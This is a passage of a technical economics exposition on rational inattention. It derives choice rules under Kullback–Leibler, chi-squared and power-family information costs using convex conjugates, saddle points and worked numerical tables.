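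The condition also leads to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for computing m. The algorithm starts from any m that gives every action positive weight and repeatedly multiplies each m(a) by the current W(a). The new weights sum to one because the average of W under m is 1, and the weights on actions not worth considering shrink toward zero.

W(a) depends on the other actions through Z(θ). Caplin and colleagues find that in simple settings the decision maker considers the actions that are best when judged individually, but in richer settings an analyst has to solve for the whole set of considered actions at once.

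### The risky action at different prices

In the running example the safe action always pays zero, so with κ = 2 and m for the overall probability of taking the risk,

Z(good) = 1 + 0.6487m and Z(bad) = 1 − 0.3297m,

where 0.6487 is e^0.5 − 1 and 0.3297 is 1 − e^(−0.4). If she considers both actions, W must be the same for each, which requires

0.6487/(1 + 0.6487m) = 0.3297/(1 − 0.3297m).

The solution is m = ½ (1/0.3297 − 1/0.6487), or about 0.746. The logit rule then gives a probability of 0.829 in the good state and 0.663 in the bad one. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges slowly to the same value of m. If it starts from 0.5, its first two iterates are 0.512 and 0.523.

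This choice rule yields 0.149 before costs. It uses 0.018 units of information, about a seventh of what the balanced test uses, and she pays 0.037 for them. That leaves her 0.112, compared with 0.1 if she takes the risk without acquiring information. The following table repeats the calculation for other prices.

| Cost scale κ | Risk taken, good state | Risk taken, bad state | Overall | Net payoff |
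|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.197 | 0.548 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.420 | 0.617 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.663 | 0.746 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |

At κ = 0.5, the experiment she designs nets 0.232, against 0.210 for the balanced test. Raising κ can make one kind of mistake less common. As κ rises from 1 to 2, she becomes slightly more likely to take the risk in the good state, because she relies more on the action that looks better beforehand. Above κ = 4.02, W for the safe action falls below 1 when m puts all its weight on the risk, so she never takes the safe action, although it is the better one in half of all cases.

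Changing the loss has a similar effect. With κ = 2, she considers both actions only if the loss in the bad state is between about 0.66 and 2.09. A smaller loss is not worth investigating, and with a larger one, such as the 2.5 used earlier, she chooses the safe action without investigating.

By Bayes' rule, her posterior on state θ when she takes action a is π(θ) e^(a(θ)/κ)/Z(θ). Dividing this by her posterior on θ when she takes action b gives e^((a(θ) − b(θ))/κ), which depends on neither the prior nor m. With two states and two considered actions, these ratios determine both posteriors. At κ = 2, she assigns probability 0.556 to the good state when she takes the risk and 0.337 when she does not. If her prior were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the two posteriors would be the same, but she would reach the lower one more often and take the risk 29 percent of the time. If her prior were outside the interval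 from 0.337 to 0.556, she would learn nothing.

### What the formula rules out

Because an exponential is never zero, any action a with positive m(a) also has positive P(a | θ) in every state, however badly it does there. The decision maker would therefore never choose the lenient test, whose fail result proves that the state is bad. The model does not fit a person who checks for one fatal flaw and walks away whenever she finds it.

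Dividing the probabilities of two considered actions gives

P(a | θ)/P(b | θ) = (m(a)/m(b)) e^((a(θ) − b(θ))/κ).

The odds in a state depend on the baseline odds and the payoff difference in that state. Here the baseline odds of taking the risk are 2.94 to 1. The good state multiplies them by e^0.5, to 4.84, and the bad state by e^(−0.4), to 1.97. The baseline has the same effect as adding 2.15 to the risky action's payoff in both states, which is why she takes the risk so often even in the bad one.

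An observer who knows the payoffs can recover κ from such data. The log odds differ by 0.9 between the two states and the payoff difference changes by 1.8, so κ = 1.8/0.9 = 2. In this model, κ alone governs how strongly choices respond to payoffs at every level of stakes, but people in experiments respond less to rewards than the model predicts.

States enter the formula only through their payoffs. Suppose the bad state splits into two, one where the product arrives visibly broken and one where it fails after a month, and the loss is 0.8 in both. The decision maker takes the risk with probability 0.663 in either state. The formula does not account for one defect being easier to spot. It also makes states with different payoffs as easy to tell apart when they are very similar as when they are very different.

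### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Logit has two older foundations. One is the additive random utility model, which yields logit only if the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological justification for this assumption. The other foundation is R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds of choosing x over y to be the same whatever else is on offer.

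The modified rule satisfies a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Matějka and McKay hold the prior and the list of actions fixed and impose two conditions on how choices vary across states. First, if two actions each lead to the same outcome in one state as in another, the odds between them must be the same in both states, even if the outcomes of other actions change. Second, when two actions lead to the same outcome as each other, the odds between them must not depend on what that outcome is. For example, if two actions both yield a mug in one state and both yield a pen in another, a decision maker who favours the first action by two to one in the mug state must also do so in the pen state. Provided that at least three actions have positive probability, the two conditions hold if and only if some weights m and payoffs reproduce the choices through the modified logit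 formula.

Luce's axiom fails when the list of actions changes, because m changes with it. This avoids an objection that Gerard Debreu raised against the axiom. In his example, a traveller who is indifferent between a train and a red bus takes each half the time. If a blue bus that differs only in colour is added, Luce's axiom gives each of the three a probability of one third, even though the traveller has no new reason to avoid the train. Matějka and McKay prove that under mutual information the traveller treats duplicates as a single action, so the train keeps its half and the buses share the rest.

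The traveller's choice also depends on how the buses' payoffs are correlated. Suppose the train pays 1/2 for certain, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, paying 1, or slow, paying 0. If one bus is fast exactly when the other is slow, the traveller never takes the train and puts all the effort into finding out which bus is fast.

Adding an action can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Another of their examples has two states and three actions. Action 1 pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, action 2 pays 1/2 in both states, and action 3 pays Y > 0 in state 1 and −Y in state 2.

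With a prior of 0.7 on state 1, κ = 1 and only the first two actions available, W for action 1 is 0.92 when all the weight is on action 2, so she always takes action 2 and learns nothing. Adding action 3 with Y = 3 gives her an attractive but risky option, so she investigates the state before taking it. If she learns that state 2 is likely, she takes action 1, which is best in that state. She now takes action 1 about 30 percent of the time overall and 96 percent of the time in state 2, and never takes action 2. No random utility model allows this increase, because in those models adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

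## The convex conjugate and the conditions for an optimal experiment

The exponential in the logit rule comes from the Kullback–Leibler generator. Other generators give a rule of the same form, with a different function in place of the exponential. Conjugation, an operation from convex analysis, gives that function.

### Costs and profits

Suppose a firm sells its product at a price of s per unit, and producing t units costs φ(t). The most it can earn at that price is

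φ*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of s·t − φ(t).

This function of the price is the *convex conjugate* of φ. Bloedel and colleagues make the same comparison to a competitive firm, whose profit function is the conjugate of its cost function. In the information problem, the quantity t is a likelihood ratio, P(a | θ)/m(a), and the price s is the payoff of an action minus a charge that depends on the state.

The slope of φ* at s is the quantity t that the firm sells at price s. If the price rises by a small amount ε, the firm earns ε more on each of the t units it already sells. Adjusting t adds almost nothing, because t was already the best quantity. Profit therefore rises by about εt.

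For Kullback–Leibler, the firm maximises st − t log t + t − 1. The derivative is zero when s = log t, so it sells t = e^s. Its profit is

φ*(s) = s e^s − s e^s + e^s − 1 = e^s − 1,

and the slope of this is e^s, the exponential of the logit rule.

For chi-squared, the firm maximises st − (t − 1)²/2. The best quantity is t = 1 + s, which yields s(1 + s) − s²/2 = s + s²/2. At prices below −1 this quantity would be negative, so the firm sells nothing and loses φ(0) = 1/2. The conjugate therefore has two pieces:

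φ*(s) = s + s²/2 if s > −1, and φ*(s) = −1/2 if s ≤ −1.

A quantity of zero means the decision maker never takes the action in that state. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, this cannot happen for any action she considers.

The table gives the other conjugates in the same way. Its last two columns show the quantity, or likelihood ratio, at two prices.

| Generator | Conjugate φ*(s) | Slope of φ* | Ratio at s = −1 | Ratio at s = 0.5 |
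|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | s + s²/2 (−1/2 if s ≤ −1) | 1 + s (0 if s ≤ −1) | 0 | 1.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler | e^s − 1 | e^s | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| Hellinger | 2s/(2 − s), for s < 2 | 4/(2 − s)² | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −log(1 − s), for s < 1 | 1/(1 − s) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Double exponential | 2 exp(e^(s/2) − 1) − 2 | exp(s/2 + e^(s/2) − 1) | 0.41 | 1.71 |

The first four rows belong to the power family, whose conjugate is ((1 + (p − 1)s)^(p/(p−1)) − 1)/p wherever 1 + (p − 1)s is positive. This tends to e^s − 1 as p approaches 1. Every conjugate in the table is zero at s = 0 and has slope 1 there. Because φ''(1) = 1 for every generator, the slopes are all close to 1 + s when s is small.

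The double exponential, a rescaled version of an entry in Bloedel and colleagues' list, is simple only as a conjugate. To recover its generator, one must solve s/2 + e^(s/2) − 1 = log t for s, which elementary functions cannot do. The solution uses Lambert's function W, the inverse of w e^w:

φ(t) = 2t log W(et) − 2t/W(et) + 2.

Bloedel and colleagues show that any convex, increasing and continuous function that is zero at zero and has slope 1 there is the conjugate of some admissible generator. Taking the conjugate of that function gives back the generator, so a modeller can start from whichever of the two is more convenient.

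With several states, the generator f takes a list of ratios y, one per state, and the conjugate takes a list of prices x:

f*(x) = max over y ≥ 0 of Σ_θ x(θ) y(θ) − f(y).

This is the profit of a firm that makes one product for each state and whose cost may depend on all the quantities together.

### The Lagrangian and the choice formula

The decision maker chooses a choice rule P to maximise her expected payoff minus the f-information of P. To keep the formulas short, let f include the cost scale κ for now. As in the derivation of logit, she can choose P and m together.

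The probabilities she assigns in each state must sum to one. Give each of these constraints a *Lagrange multiplier* λ(θ), a price per unit of probability in state θ. The *Lagrangian* adds the priced constraints to her objective:

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_a P(a | θ) a(θ) − Σ_a m(a) f(P(a | ·)/m(a)) + Σ_θ λ(θ) (1 − Σ_a P(a | θ)).

Here P(a | ·) is the list of probabilities of action a, one for each state. Now let y_a(θ) = P(a | θ)/m(a) and replace each P(a | θ) by m(a) y_a(θ). Collecting the terms for each action gives

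Σ_θ λ(θ) + Σ_a m(a) [Σ_θ (π(θ) a(θ) − λ(θ)) y_a(θ) − f(y_a)].

The multipliers now enforce the constraints, so she can choose the ratios for each action separately. The expression in square brackets is the profit of a firm that sells y_a(θ) units of product θ at price π(θ)a(θ) − λ(θ). At the best ratios it equals f*(πa − λ), where πa multiplies the payoff in each state by the prior. This leaves

L(m, λ) = Σ_a m(a) f*(πa − λ) + Σ_θ λ(θ),

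which she maximises over m after minimising over λ. The order of these two steps does not affect the value, because L is linear in m and convex in λ.

Bloedel and colleagues' main theorem states that the reduction loses nothing. A choice rule is optimal if and only if it has the form

P(a | θ) = m(a) ∂_θ f*(πa − λ)

for some *saddle point* (m, λ), a pair at which no other m raises L and no other λ lowers it. The symbol ∂_θ means the slope of f* with respect to the price for state θ. The m in this formula is an f-mean of the choice rule, and L at the saddle point equals her net payoff. She now has one number to find for each action and one for each state, instead of a probability for every action in every state.

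Two conditions identify the saddle points. The *support condition* concerns m. Since L is linear in m, all the weight must fall on actions with the highest value of f*(πa − λ):

f*(πa − λ) = max over b of f*(πb − λ) whenever m(a) > 0.

An action that falls short of this maximum is outside her consideration set. The *adding-up condition* comes from minimising over λ, and makes her probabilities sum to one in every state:

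Σ_a m(a) ∂_θ f*(πa − λ) = 1 for every θ.

The multiplier λ(θ) measures how much her net payoff would rise, per unit of extra probability, if she had slightly more than one unit to distribute in state θ. It is high in states where actions have high payoffs. A high multiplier lowers the price for every action in that state, so an action needs a higher payoff there for her to take it as often as she would with a lower multiplier.

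Several experiments can be optimal, for instance when two actions are duplicates. Bloedel and colleagues show that a single list of multipliers then generates all of them, each with its own m. Since the ratios y_a depend on λ and not on m, she takes a considered action at the same posterior in every optimal experiment. The optimal experiments can differ only in how often she reaches each posterior.

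### Three conditions on the cost

The theorem needs three assumptions about f.

The generator must eventually rise faster than any straight line. This assumption keeps the conjugate finite at every price, so the formula works for any payoffs. It also makes the cost infinite if she ever takes an action to which m gives no weight. Reverse Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger fail the assumption because their marginal costs never exceed 1 and 2, respectively. At those prices the firm would sell without limit, so the conjugates in the table are finite only below them.

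The generator must also be strictly convex wherever it has a slope. If it were linear on an interval, every quantity in that interval would earn the same profit at one price, and the conjugate would have a kink at that price. Strict convexity rules out such ties, so each list of prices leads to exactly one list of ratios.

Finally, f must stay finite for small moves away from the point where every ratio is 1, in the directions the cost permits. This guarantees that the multipliers exist. To prove it, Bloedel and colleagues let the probabilities in state θ sum to x(θ) instead of 1, and write V(x) for the best net payoff the decision maker could then reach. V is concave and is finite exactly where f is finite. The multipliers are the slopes of V at the point where every x(θ) is 1. A concave function has finite slopes inside the region where it is finite, but its slope can become infinite at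 the edge, and then no finite multiplier would enforce the constraint.

Chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler and the double exponential satisfy all three assumptions.

### One multiplier at a time

In general the adding-up conditions for different states are linked, because the slope of f* in one state can depend on the prices in all of them. Csiszár information removes the link. With the cost scale written out again, its generator is κ Σ_θ π(θ) φ(y(θ)), and the firm's problem splits into one problem per state:

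f*(x) = κ Σ_θ π(θ) φ*(x(θ)/(κπ(θ))).

Let ℓ(θ) = λ(θ)/π(θ), the multiplier measured in units of payoff. The choice formula becomes

P(a | θ) = m(a) (φ*)'((a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ),

and the adding-up condition for state θ is

Σ_a m(a) (φ*)'((a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ) = 1.

Once m is fixed, this is one equation in one unknown, ℓ(θ). Its left side falls as ℓ(θ) rises, so bisection can solve it. The solution lies between the lowest and highest payoffs of the considered actions in state θ. If ℓ(θ) were above all of these payoffs, every ratio would be below 1 and the probabilities would sum to less than 1.

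Kullback–Leibler provides a check, since (φ*)'(s) = e^s:

P(a | θ) = m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ) e^(−ℓ(θ)/κ),

e^(ℓ(θ)/κ) = Σ_b m(b) e^(b(θ)/κ) = Z(θ),

P(a | θ) = m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ)/Z(θ).

This is the modified logit rule. The support condition also becomes the one Caplin and colleagues found, because f*(πa − λ) is now κ(W(a) − 1), which must be zero for every considered action and at most zero for all others.

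In the running example with κ = 2, the multipliers ℓ are 0.789 in the good state and −0.564 in the bad one. Their average, 0.112, is her net payoff. She would therefore be willing to exchange the whole problem for a single action that paid these amounts in the two states. Bloedel and colleagues point out that Muller-Itten, Armenter and Stangebye call such a list of payoffs an *ignorance equivalent*. Under other Csiszár costs the average of ℓ need not equal the net payoff, because the common value of f*(πa − λ) for the considered actions need not be zero.

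The double exponential shows how the method works without a formula for the cost. Take κ = 0.5, and define an action's *score* as f*(πa − λ), which is

κ Σ_θ π(θ) φ*((a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ).

We start from the Kullback–Leibler value m = 0.548 for the risky action. We solve one equation per state for ℓ and then compute the scores, which are −0.029 for the risky action and −0.036 for the safe one, so m should be higher. At m = 0.56 the scores are −0.033 and −0.030, so m should be lower. The two scores are equal at about m = 0.556.

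| Generator, κ = 0.5 | m, risky action | ℓ, good state | ℓ, bad state | Risk taken, good state | Risk taken, bad state | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.548 | 0.752 | −0.288 | 0.900 | 0.197 | 0.232 |
| Double exponential | 0.556 | 0.782 | −0.265 | 0.882 | 0.215 | 0.227 |

She makes more mistakes of both kinds under the double exponential than under Kullback–Leibler. To avoid a mistake, she must push the likelihood ratio of the wrong action well below 1, which costs more under the double exponential. Her overall probability of taking the risk is 0.549, slightly below m, whereas the two are always equal under Kullback–Leibler.

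At κ = 2 the two generators give almost the same results. The double exponential gives probabilities of 0.828 and 0.664, and the other generator gives 0.829 and 0.663. When information is costly she acquires little of it, so all her likelihood ratios stay close to 1, where the generators nearly coincide.

### From payoffs to behaviour

The same optimum can be written in terms of the cost itself. At the best ratio, marginal cost equals price:

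κ φ'(P(a | θ)/m(a)) = a(θ) − ℓ(θ).

This equation gives the payoffs that would make a given set of choice probabilities optimal. Predicting choices from payoffs requires inverting φ', and its inverse is (φ*)'. Similarly, a firm's marginal cost curve gives the cost of the last unit at each quantity, and its inverse is the supply curve, which gives the quantity the firm supplies at each price.

Which version is easier to use depends on what the analyst already knows. Bloedel and colleagues find the cost version most useful for finding a cost or a set of payoffs that would produce a given behaviour, as when testing a model against choice data or designing incentives. A simple cost is of little help in predicting behaviour if its conjugate is intractable. They know of no closed-form conjugate for several costs in recent work, even though the costs themselves have simple formulas.

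The conjugate also makes it easier to see the effect of a change in the problem. Suppose the safe action becomes more attractive in the good state only. Under a Csiszár cost, this change affects the experiment through ℓ(good) and m, and nothing changes in the bad state if m is held fixed. Under a general f, the change can affect the bad state directly, because the slope for one state may depend on payoffs in another.

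The idea that choice probabilities are the slopes of a convex function is older than rational inattention. Bloedel and colleagues trace it to the Williams–Daly–Zachary lemma, which shows that the probabilities in an additive random utility model are the slopes of the expected highest utility. The slopes in their formula are instead likelihood ratios, which must be multiplied by an m that the decision maker chooses to give choice probabilities.

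### Computing the solution

The saddle point has a closed form in special cases, such as the chi-squared cost when information is expensive enough that the decision maker never rules out a state. Otherwise it has to be found numerically.

For Csiszár information, we can search over m alone, recomputing the multipliers state by state for each trial value. The resulting objective is concave in m, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. We did this by hand for two actions in the example above.

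For a general f, Bloedel and colleagues suggest the Saddle-Point Mirror Prox algorithm, which updates m and λ together. If each step simply adjusts m to raise L and λ to lower it, the steps can circle a saddle point without reaching it. Mirror Prox instead takes a trial step, finds the best directions at the trial point, and then steps from the original point in those directions. It needs a bounded region to search for λ, and Bloedel and colleagues show how to calculate one from the payoffs and the cost.

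Some costs allow a method closer to the one for mutual information. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) adapts the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to α-mutual information, a one-parameter generalisation of Shannon's measure.

### Knowing the payoffs but choosing imprecisely

People may choose inconsistently even when they have nothing to learn. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who knows the utility u(z) of each option z and picks the probabilities p(z) that maximise

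Σ_z [u(z) p(z) − c(p(z))],

where c is a strictly convex function. They call this *additive perturbed utility*. The function c may represent the effort of carrying out a choice without slips. It may also reflect a wish to randomise, which Fudenberg and colleagues show can arise when someone is unsure of her own tastes and hedges against the worst case.

This model matches Csiszár information when the actions are interchangeable under the prior. With n such actions, there is an optimal experiment with m(a) = 1/n for each of them. In state θ, the decision maker's probabilities then maximise

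Σ_a [a(θ) p(a) − (κ/n) φ(n p(a))],

which is additive perturbed utility with c(q) = (κ/n) φ(nq). Bloedel and colleagues prove the converse as well: for any suitable c, the generator φ(t) = n c(t/n)/κ leads to the same choices. An observer who knows the payoffs in each state therefore cannot tell from such choices whether the person knew the payoffs and chose imprecisely or had to pay to learn them.

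Three generators correspond to functions c that were already in use. Kullback–Leibler gives q log q, which produces logit. Chi-squared gives a quadratic, which Fudenberg and colleagues find implicit in work by Rosenthal. Reverse Kullback–Leibler gives −log q, which Harsanyi used in game theory.

The match holds only for a fixed number of actions, n. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same c for every list of options, whereas (κ/n) φ(nq) usually changes with n. Under chi-squared, for example, its quadratic term is κnq²/2, which doubles when the number of actions doubles. Under Kullback–Leibler, only terms proportional to q change, and these sum to a constant that does not depend on her choice. For costs other than mutual information, varying the number of interchangeable actions could therefore help to distinguish the two explanations.

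Suppose κ = 1 and an employer must hire one of three applicants who are interchangeable before the employer learns anything. In one state, hiring them would pay 2, 1 and 0. Under Kullback–Leibler, which gives logit, each is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to be hired as the next best. The double exponential gives probabilities of 0.663, 0.234 and 0.102. Better applicants are still more likely to be hired, but equal payoff gaps no longer give equal odds. The odds are 2.83 between the first two applicants and 2.29 between the last two.

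In another state, the third applicant is as good as the first, so the payoffs are 2, 1 and 2. The odds between the first two fall from 2.83 to 2.56, even though neither has changed. The stronger third applicant raises ℓ, which lowers the price for both. With the exponential conjugate, a change in ℓ cancels out of the odds, but with other conjugates it does not.

Fudenberg and colleagues call the property that remains *ordinal IIA*, a weaker form of Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires an increasing function that can be applied to each probability so that the ratio of the transformed probabilities of any two options is the same in every list that contains both. They prove that this holds exactly when additive perturbed utility fits the data, provided that all probabilities are positive and the data cover every list of two or three options. In the employer's problem,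 the states correspond to the lists. The function is exp(c'(q)), and the ratio for two applicants is e raised to the difference in their payoffs.

### The reference distribution as salience

When the actions are not interchangeable, m usually favours some over others. In each state, the decision maker then maximises

Σ_a [a(θ) p(a) − κ m(a) φ(p(a)/m(a))],

which is additive perturbed utility with a weight on each action.

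The weights in the reference distribution are the probabilities with which she takes each action when her choice makes no difference to her payoff. If the running example had a third state in which both actions paid 0, they would have the same price in that state and therefore the same likelihood ratio. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this ratio would be 1, and she would take each action with probability m(a).

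Bloedel and colleagues call m(a) the *salience* of action a. They define one action as more salient than another if the decision maker is at least as likely to take it in every state where the two give the same payoff. For two actions that give the same payoff in at least one state, they prove that the first is more salient exactly when its m is at least as high. The proof needs a generator whose conjugate always has a positive slope, since otherwise both probabilities could be zero.

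So when two considered actions have the same payoff, the odds between them are m(a)/m(b), whatever that payoff is. This is one of the two conditions that Matějka and McKay used to characterise the modified logit rule, and every such Csiszár cost satisfies it. The employer's choice violates the other condition, because the odds between the first two applicants change even though their own payoffs do not. Bloedel and colleagues show that with at least five states, mutual information is the only Csiszár cost with a smooth generator to satisfy this other condition in every decision problem.

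Other models of choice use similar weights but take them as given. Mattsson and Weibull (2002) combined fixed weights with the Kullback–Leibler form and treated the weights as a default pattern of choice. Chambers and co-authors (2025) used a quadratic form and interpreted the weights as the inherent prominence of each option. Fixed weights suit cases where an option attracts attention by itself, through a bright package or a place at the top of a list. In Bloedel and colleagues' model, the decision maker chooses the weights, and they change with her prior, the payoffs and the price of information.

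The two approaches differ on products that are worse than some alternative in every state. The conjugate rises with the payoff, so wherever it is strictly increasing, such a product scores below the alternative, fails the support condition and has zero salience. The model therefore cannot describe a shopper who sometimes buys the product because of its packaging, but fixed weights can.

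## Chi-squared and other power divergences

The reference distribution m rarely has a formula under Kullback–Leibler, but it does under the chi-squared generator when information is costly enough. Bloedel and colleagues use this case to show that the difficulty of finding a formula comes from mutual information, not from Csiszár information in general.

### Probabilities linear in payoffs

The conjugate of the chi-squared generator has slope 1 + s at any price s above −1. If all prices stay in that range, the choice formula becomes

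P(a | θ) = m(a) [1 + (a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ],

and the probabilities in state θ sum to one only if

ℓ(θ) = Σ_b m(b) b(θ).

So ℓ(θ) is the decision maker's average payoff in state θ if she draws her action from m without observing a signal. An action whose payoff equals this average is chosen with probability m(a). Each unit of payoff above the average raises that probability by m(a)/κ, and each unit below lowers it by the same amount, so the probability is linear in the payoff rather than exponential.

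Bloedel and colleagues require the cost scale κ to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs anywhere in the problem. Since ℓ(θ) is an average of payoffs, no action's payoff falls below it by more than this difference. Every price is then above −1, and every action in m keeps a positive probability in every state. The argument needs only a bound on payoff differences within each state, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

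It remains to find m. In state θ, let V(θ) be the variance of the payoff when actions are drawn from m. Using the linear rule instead of m raises her expected payoff in that state by V(θ)/κ, and the information costs her half of that. The net gain is V(θ)/2κ. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so her problem is to choose m to maximise

Σ_a m(a) μ(a) + (1/4κ) Σ_a Σ_b m(a) m(b) D(a, b).

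Here μ(a) = Σ_θ π(θ) a(θ) is the average payoff of action a under the prior, and D(a, b) = Σ_θ π(θ) (a(θ) − b(θ))² is the average squared difference between the payoffs of a and b.

The first term favours actions that are good on average. The second favours actions that pay off differently from each other, because information is useful only for choosing between such actions. As κ rises, the second term matters less. Duplicates have D = 0, so only the combined weight of the red bus and the blue bus matters, and the train's share stays at one half, as it does under mutual information.

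This is a *quadratic program*, and its objective is concave. At the optimum, every action with m(a) > 0 has the same value of

μ(a) + (1/2κ) Σ_b m(b) D(a, b),

and no other action has a higher one. These are linear equations in m. An analyst can guess which actions belong in m, solve the equations, and check that no excluded action does better.

### The risky action again

In the running example, μ is 0.1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and D = 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.82. The payoffs range from −0.8 to 1, so κ = 2 satisfies the condition. With m for the weight on the risky action, she maximises

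0.1m + 0.205m(1 − m).

The maximum is at m = 0.744. In the good state, ℓ is therefore 0.744, and she takes the risk with probability 0.744 × (1 + 0.256/2) = 0.839. In the bad state, ℓ is −0.595, and she takes the risk with probability 0.744 × (1 − 0.205/2) = 0.668. Her overall probability of taking the risk is 0.753, slightly above m.

| κ | Good state, Kullback–Leibler | Good state, chi-squared | Bad state, Kullback–Leibler | Bad state, chi-squared | Net payoff, Kullback–Leibler | Net payoff, chi-squared |
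|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.933 | 1 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.857 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.154 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.112 | 0.113 |

At κ = 2 the two costs are almost equal because likelihood ratios stay near 1, where the generators nearly coincide. The quadratic program therefore also gives a quick approximation for other Csiszár costs when κ is large compared with the payoffs.

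When the cost scale κ is small, the predictions differ qualitatively from those under mutual information. In this example, the linear formula holds down to a κ of about 0.57, well below what Bloedel and colleagues' condition requires. When κ is below 0.57, the decision maker always takes the risk in the good state, so taking the safe action proves that the state is bad. The lenient test has this same structure. At κ = 0.5, for instance, her optimal experiment passes every good state and 14 percent of bad ones. Once κ is 0.4 or less, she learns the state perfectly, which no decision maker with a mutual information cost would do here.

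### Actions with uncorrelated payoffs

The program becomes simpler still when the payoffs of different actions are uncorrelated under the prior and every action is risky. Write σ²(a) for the variance of action a's payoff across states, and let

v(a) = κμ(a) + ½(μ(a)² + σ²(a)).

Bloedel and colleagues show that

m(a) = max(v(a) − βμ(a) − γ, 0)/σ²(a), where β = Σ_b m(b) μ(b).

Only β and γ remain to be found, however many actions there are. The constant γ makes the weights sum to one, and actions whose adjusted value v(a) − βμ(a) is below γ get zero weight.

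Suppose an employer can hire one of three applicants whose payoffs are independent and average zero. The first two are each worth 1 or −1, and the third is worth 2 or −2, with equal chances. The variances are 1, 1 and 4, and the formula reduces to m(a) = ½ − γ/σ²(a). The weights sum to one when γ = 2/9, so they are 0.278, 0.278 and 0.444. The third applicant gets the most weight despite being no better on average, because the employer stands to gain more from learning about that one. As long as the averages are equal and the linear formula applies, κ doesn't affect m, only how far the employer departs from it after learning something.

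### Chosen weights and fixed weights

The same linear rule appears in a model without information costs. *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2025) gives each option a utility and a fixed salience, and a person trades off expected utility against a quadratic cost of choosing any one option too often. The probability of an option is its share of total salience plus its salience times the difference between its utility and the salience-weighted average. If each salience is m(a)/κ, this is the chi-squared rule for a single state, and in both models an option has positive probability exactly when its utility is above the average minus κ.

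Economists have long used demand systems in which market shares are linear in a product's quality minus its price. Chambers and colleagues obtain closed-form solutions for competing firms that choose prices, quality and advertising, where advertising works by raising salience.

The two models make different predictions when an option is added. In a model with information costs, the new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. That can't happen in their model because, as Chambers and colleagues prove, it is a random utility model.

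A variant of Matějka and McKay's example shows the contrast under chi-squared. State 1 has prior probability 0.7, and κ is 4.5. Action 1 yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action 2 yields 1/2 in both. With only these two actions available, the decision maker always takes action 2. If she can also take action 3, which yields 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, the solution is m = (1/11, 0, 10/11), and she takes action 1 about 8 percent of the time overall and 15 percent of the time in state 2.

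### The power family

The power family includes chi-squared (p = 2) and Kullback–Leibler (p = 1). Ui solves the information problem for the whole family, including negative p. Ui indexes the family by α = 1 − 2p, which gives chi-squared (α = −3), Kullback–Leibler (α = −1), Hellinger (α = 0) and reverse Kullback–Leibler (α = 1).

As before, the reference weights are the power means of the choice probabilities across states, divided by their sum Z. The cost before scaling is (Z^p − 1)/(p(p − 1)), with the usual limits at p = 0 and p = 1. We can check these formulas against the chi-squared solution of the running example. At κ = 2, the root mean squares are 0.758 for the risky action and 0.261 for the safe one, so Z = 1.019. Dividing 0.758 by 1.019 gives m = 0.744, as before. The cost before scaling is (1.019² − 1)/2, or about 0.0195, and the scaled cost is twice that.

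*Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* derives the same reference distribution from a different divergence, Rényi's. Its cost is (p/(p − 1)) log Z for positive p other than 1. For a given p, the two costs rank all experiments in the same order because both increase as Z moves away from 1, but they grow at different rates as the decision maker learns more.

Given m, the choice rule is

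P(a | θ) = m(a) [1 + (p − 1)(a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ]^(1/(p − 1)),

where a negative bracket counts as zero when p is above 1. The function of the payoff is a *q-exponential*, with q = 2 − p. Constantino Tsallis introduced it in statistical physics in 1988, and Nakayama (2013) used it to model how drivers choose routes. At p = −1, for example, the likelihood ratio is 1/√(1 − 2s), where s is the price (a(θ) − ℓ(θ))/κ.

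Bloedel and colleagues' theorem does not cover values of p below 1, because the generator then grows too slowly. Ui works directly from the closed-form cost and asks whether any small shift in m would raise the decision maker's net payoff. A choice rule is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. In each state, the probabilities are a best response to m, where m is the power-mean reference of the choice rule itself.
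2. Let r(a, θ) be the likelihood ratio that the q-exponential assigns to action a in state θ. For every action in m, the average of r(a, θ)^p across states is at least as high as for any other action if p is positive, and at least as low if p is negative. At p = 0, the average of log r replaces it and must be highest.

All actions in m have the same average, Z^p, because m is built from power means. The second condition therefore matters only for actions not in m. At p = 1, this condition is the same as that of Caplin and colleagues.

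The next table solves the running example at κ = 0.5 for five members of the family.

| p | m, risky action | Risk taken, good state | Risk taken, bad state | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.541 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.257 |
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | 0.548 | 0.900 | 0.197 | 0.232 |
| 1/2 (Hellinger) | 0.566 | 0.867 | 0.235 | 0.221 |
| 0 (reverse Kullback–Leibler) | 0.594 | 0.850 | 0.275 | 0.212 |
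| −1 | 0.681 | 0.852 | 0.366 | 0.197 |

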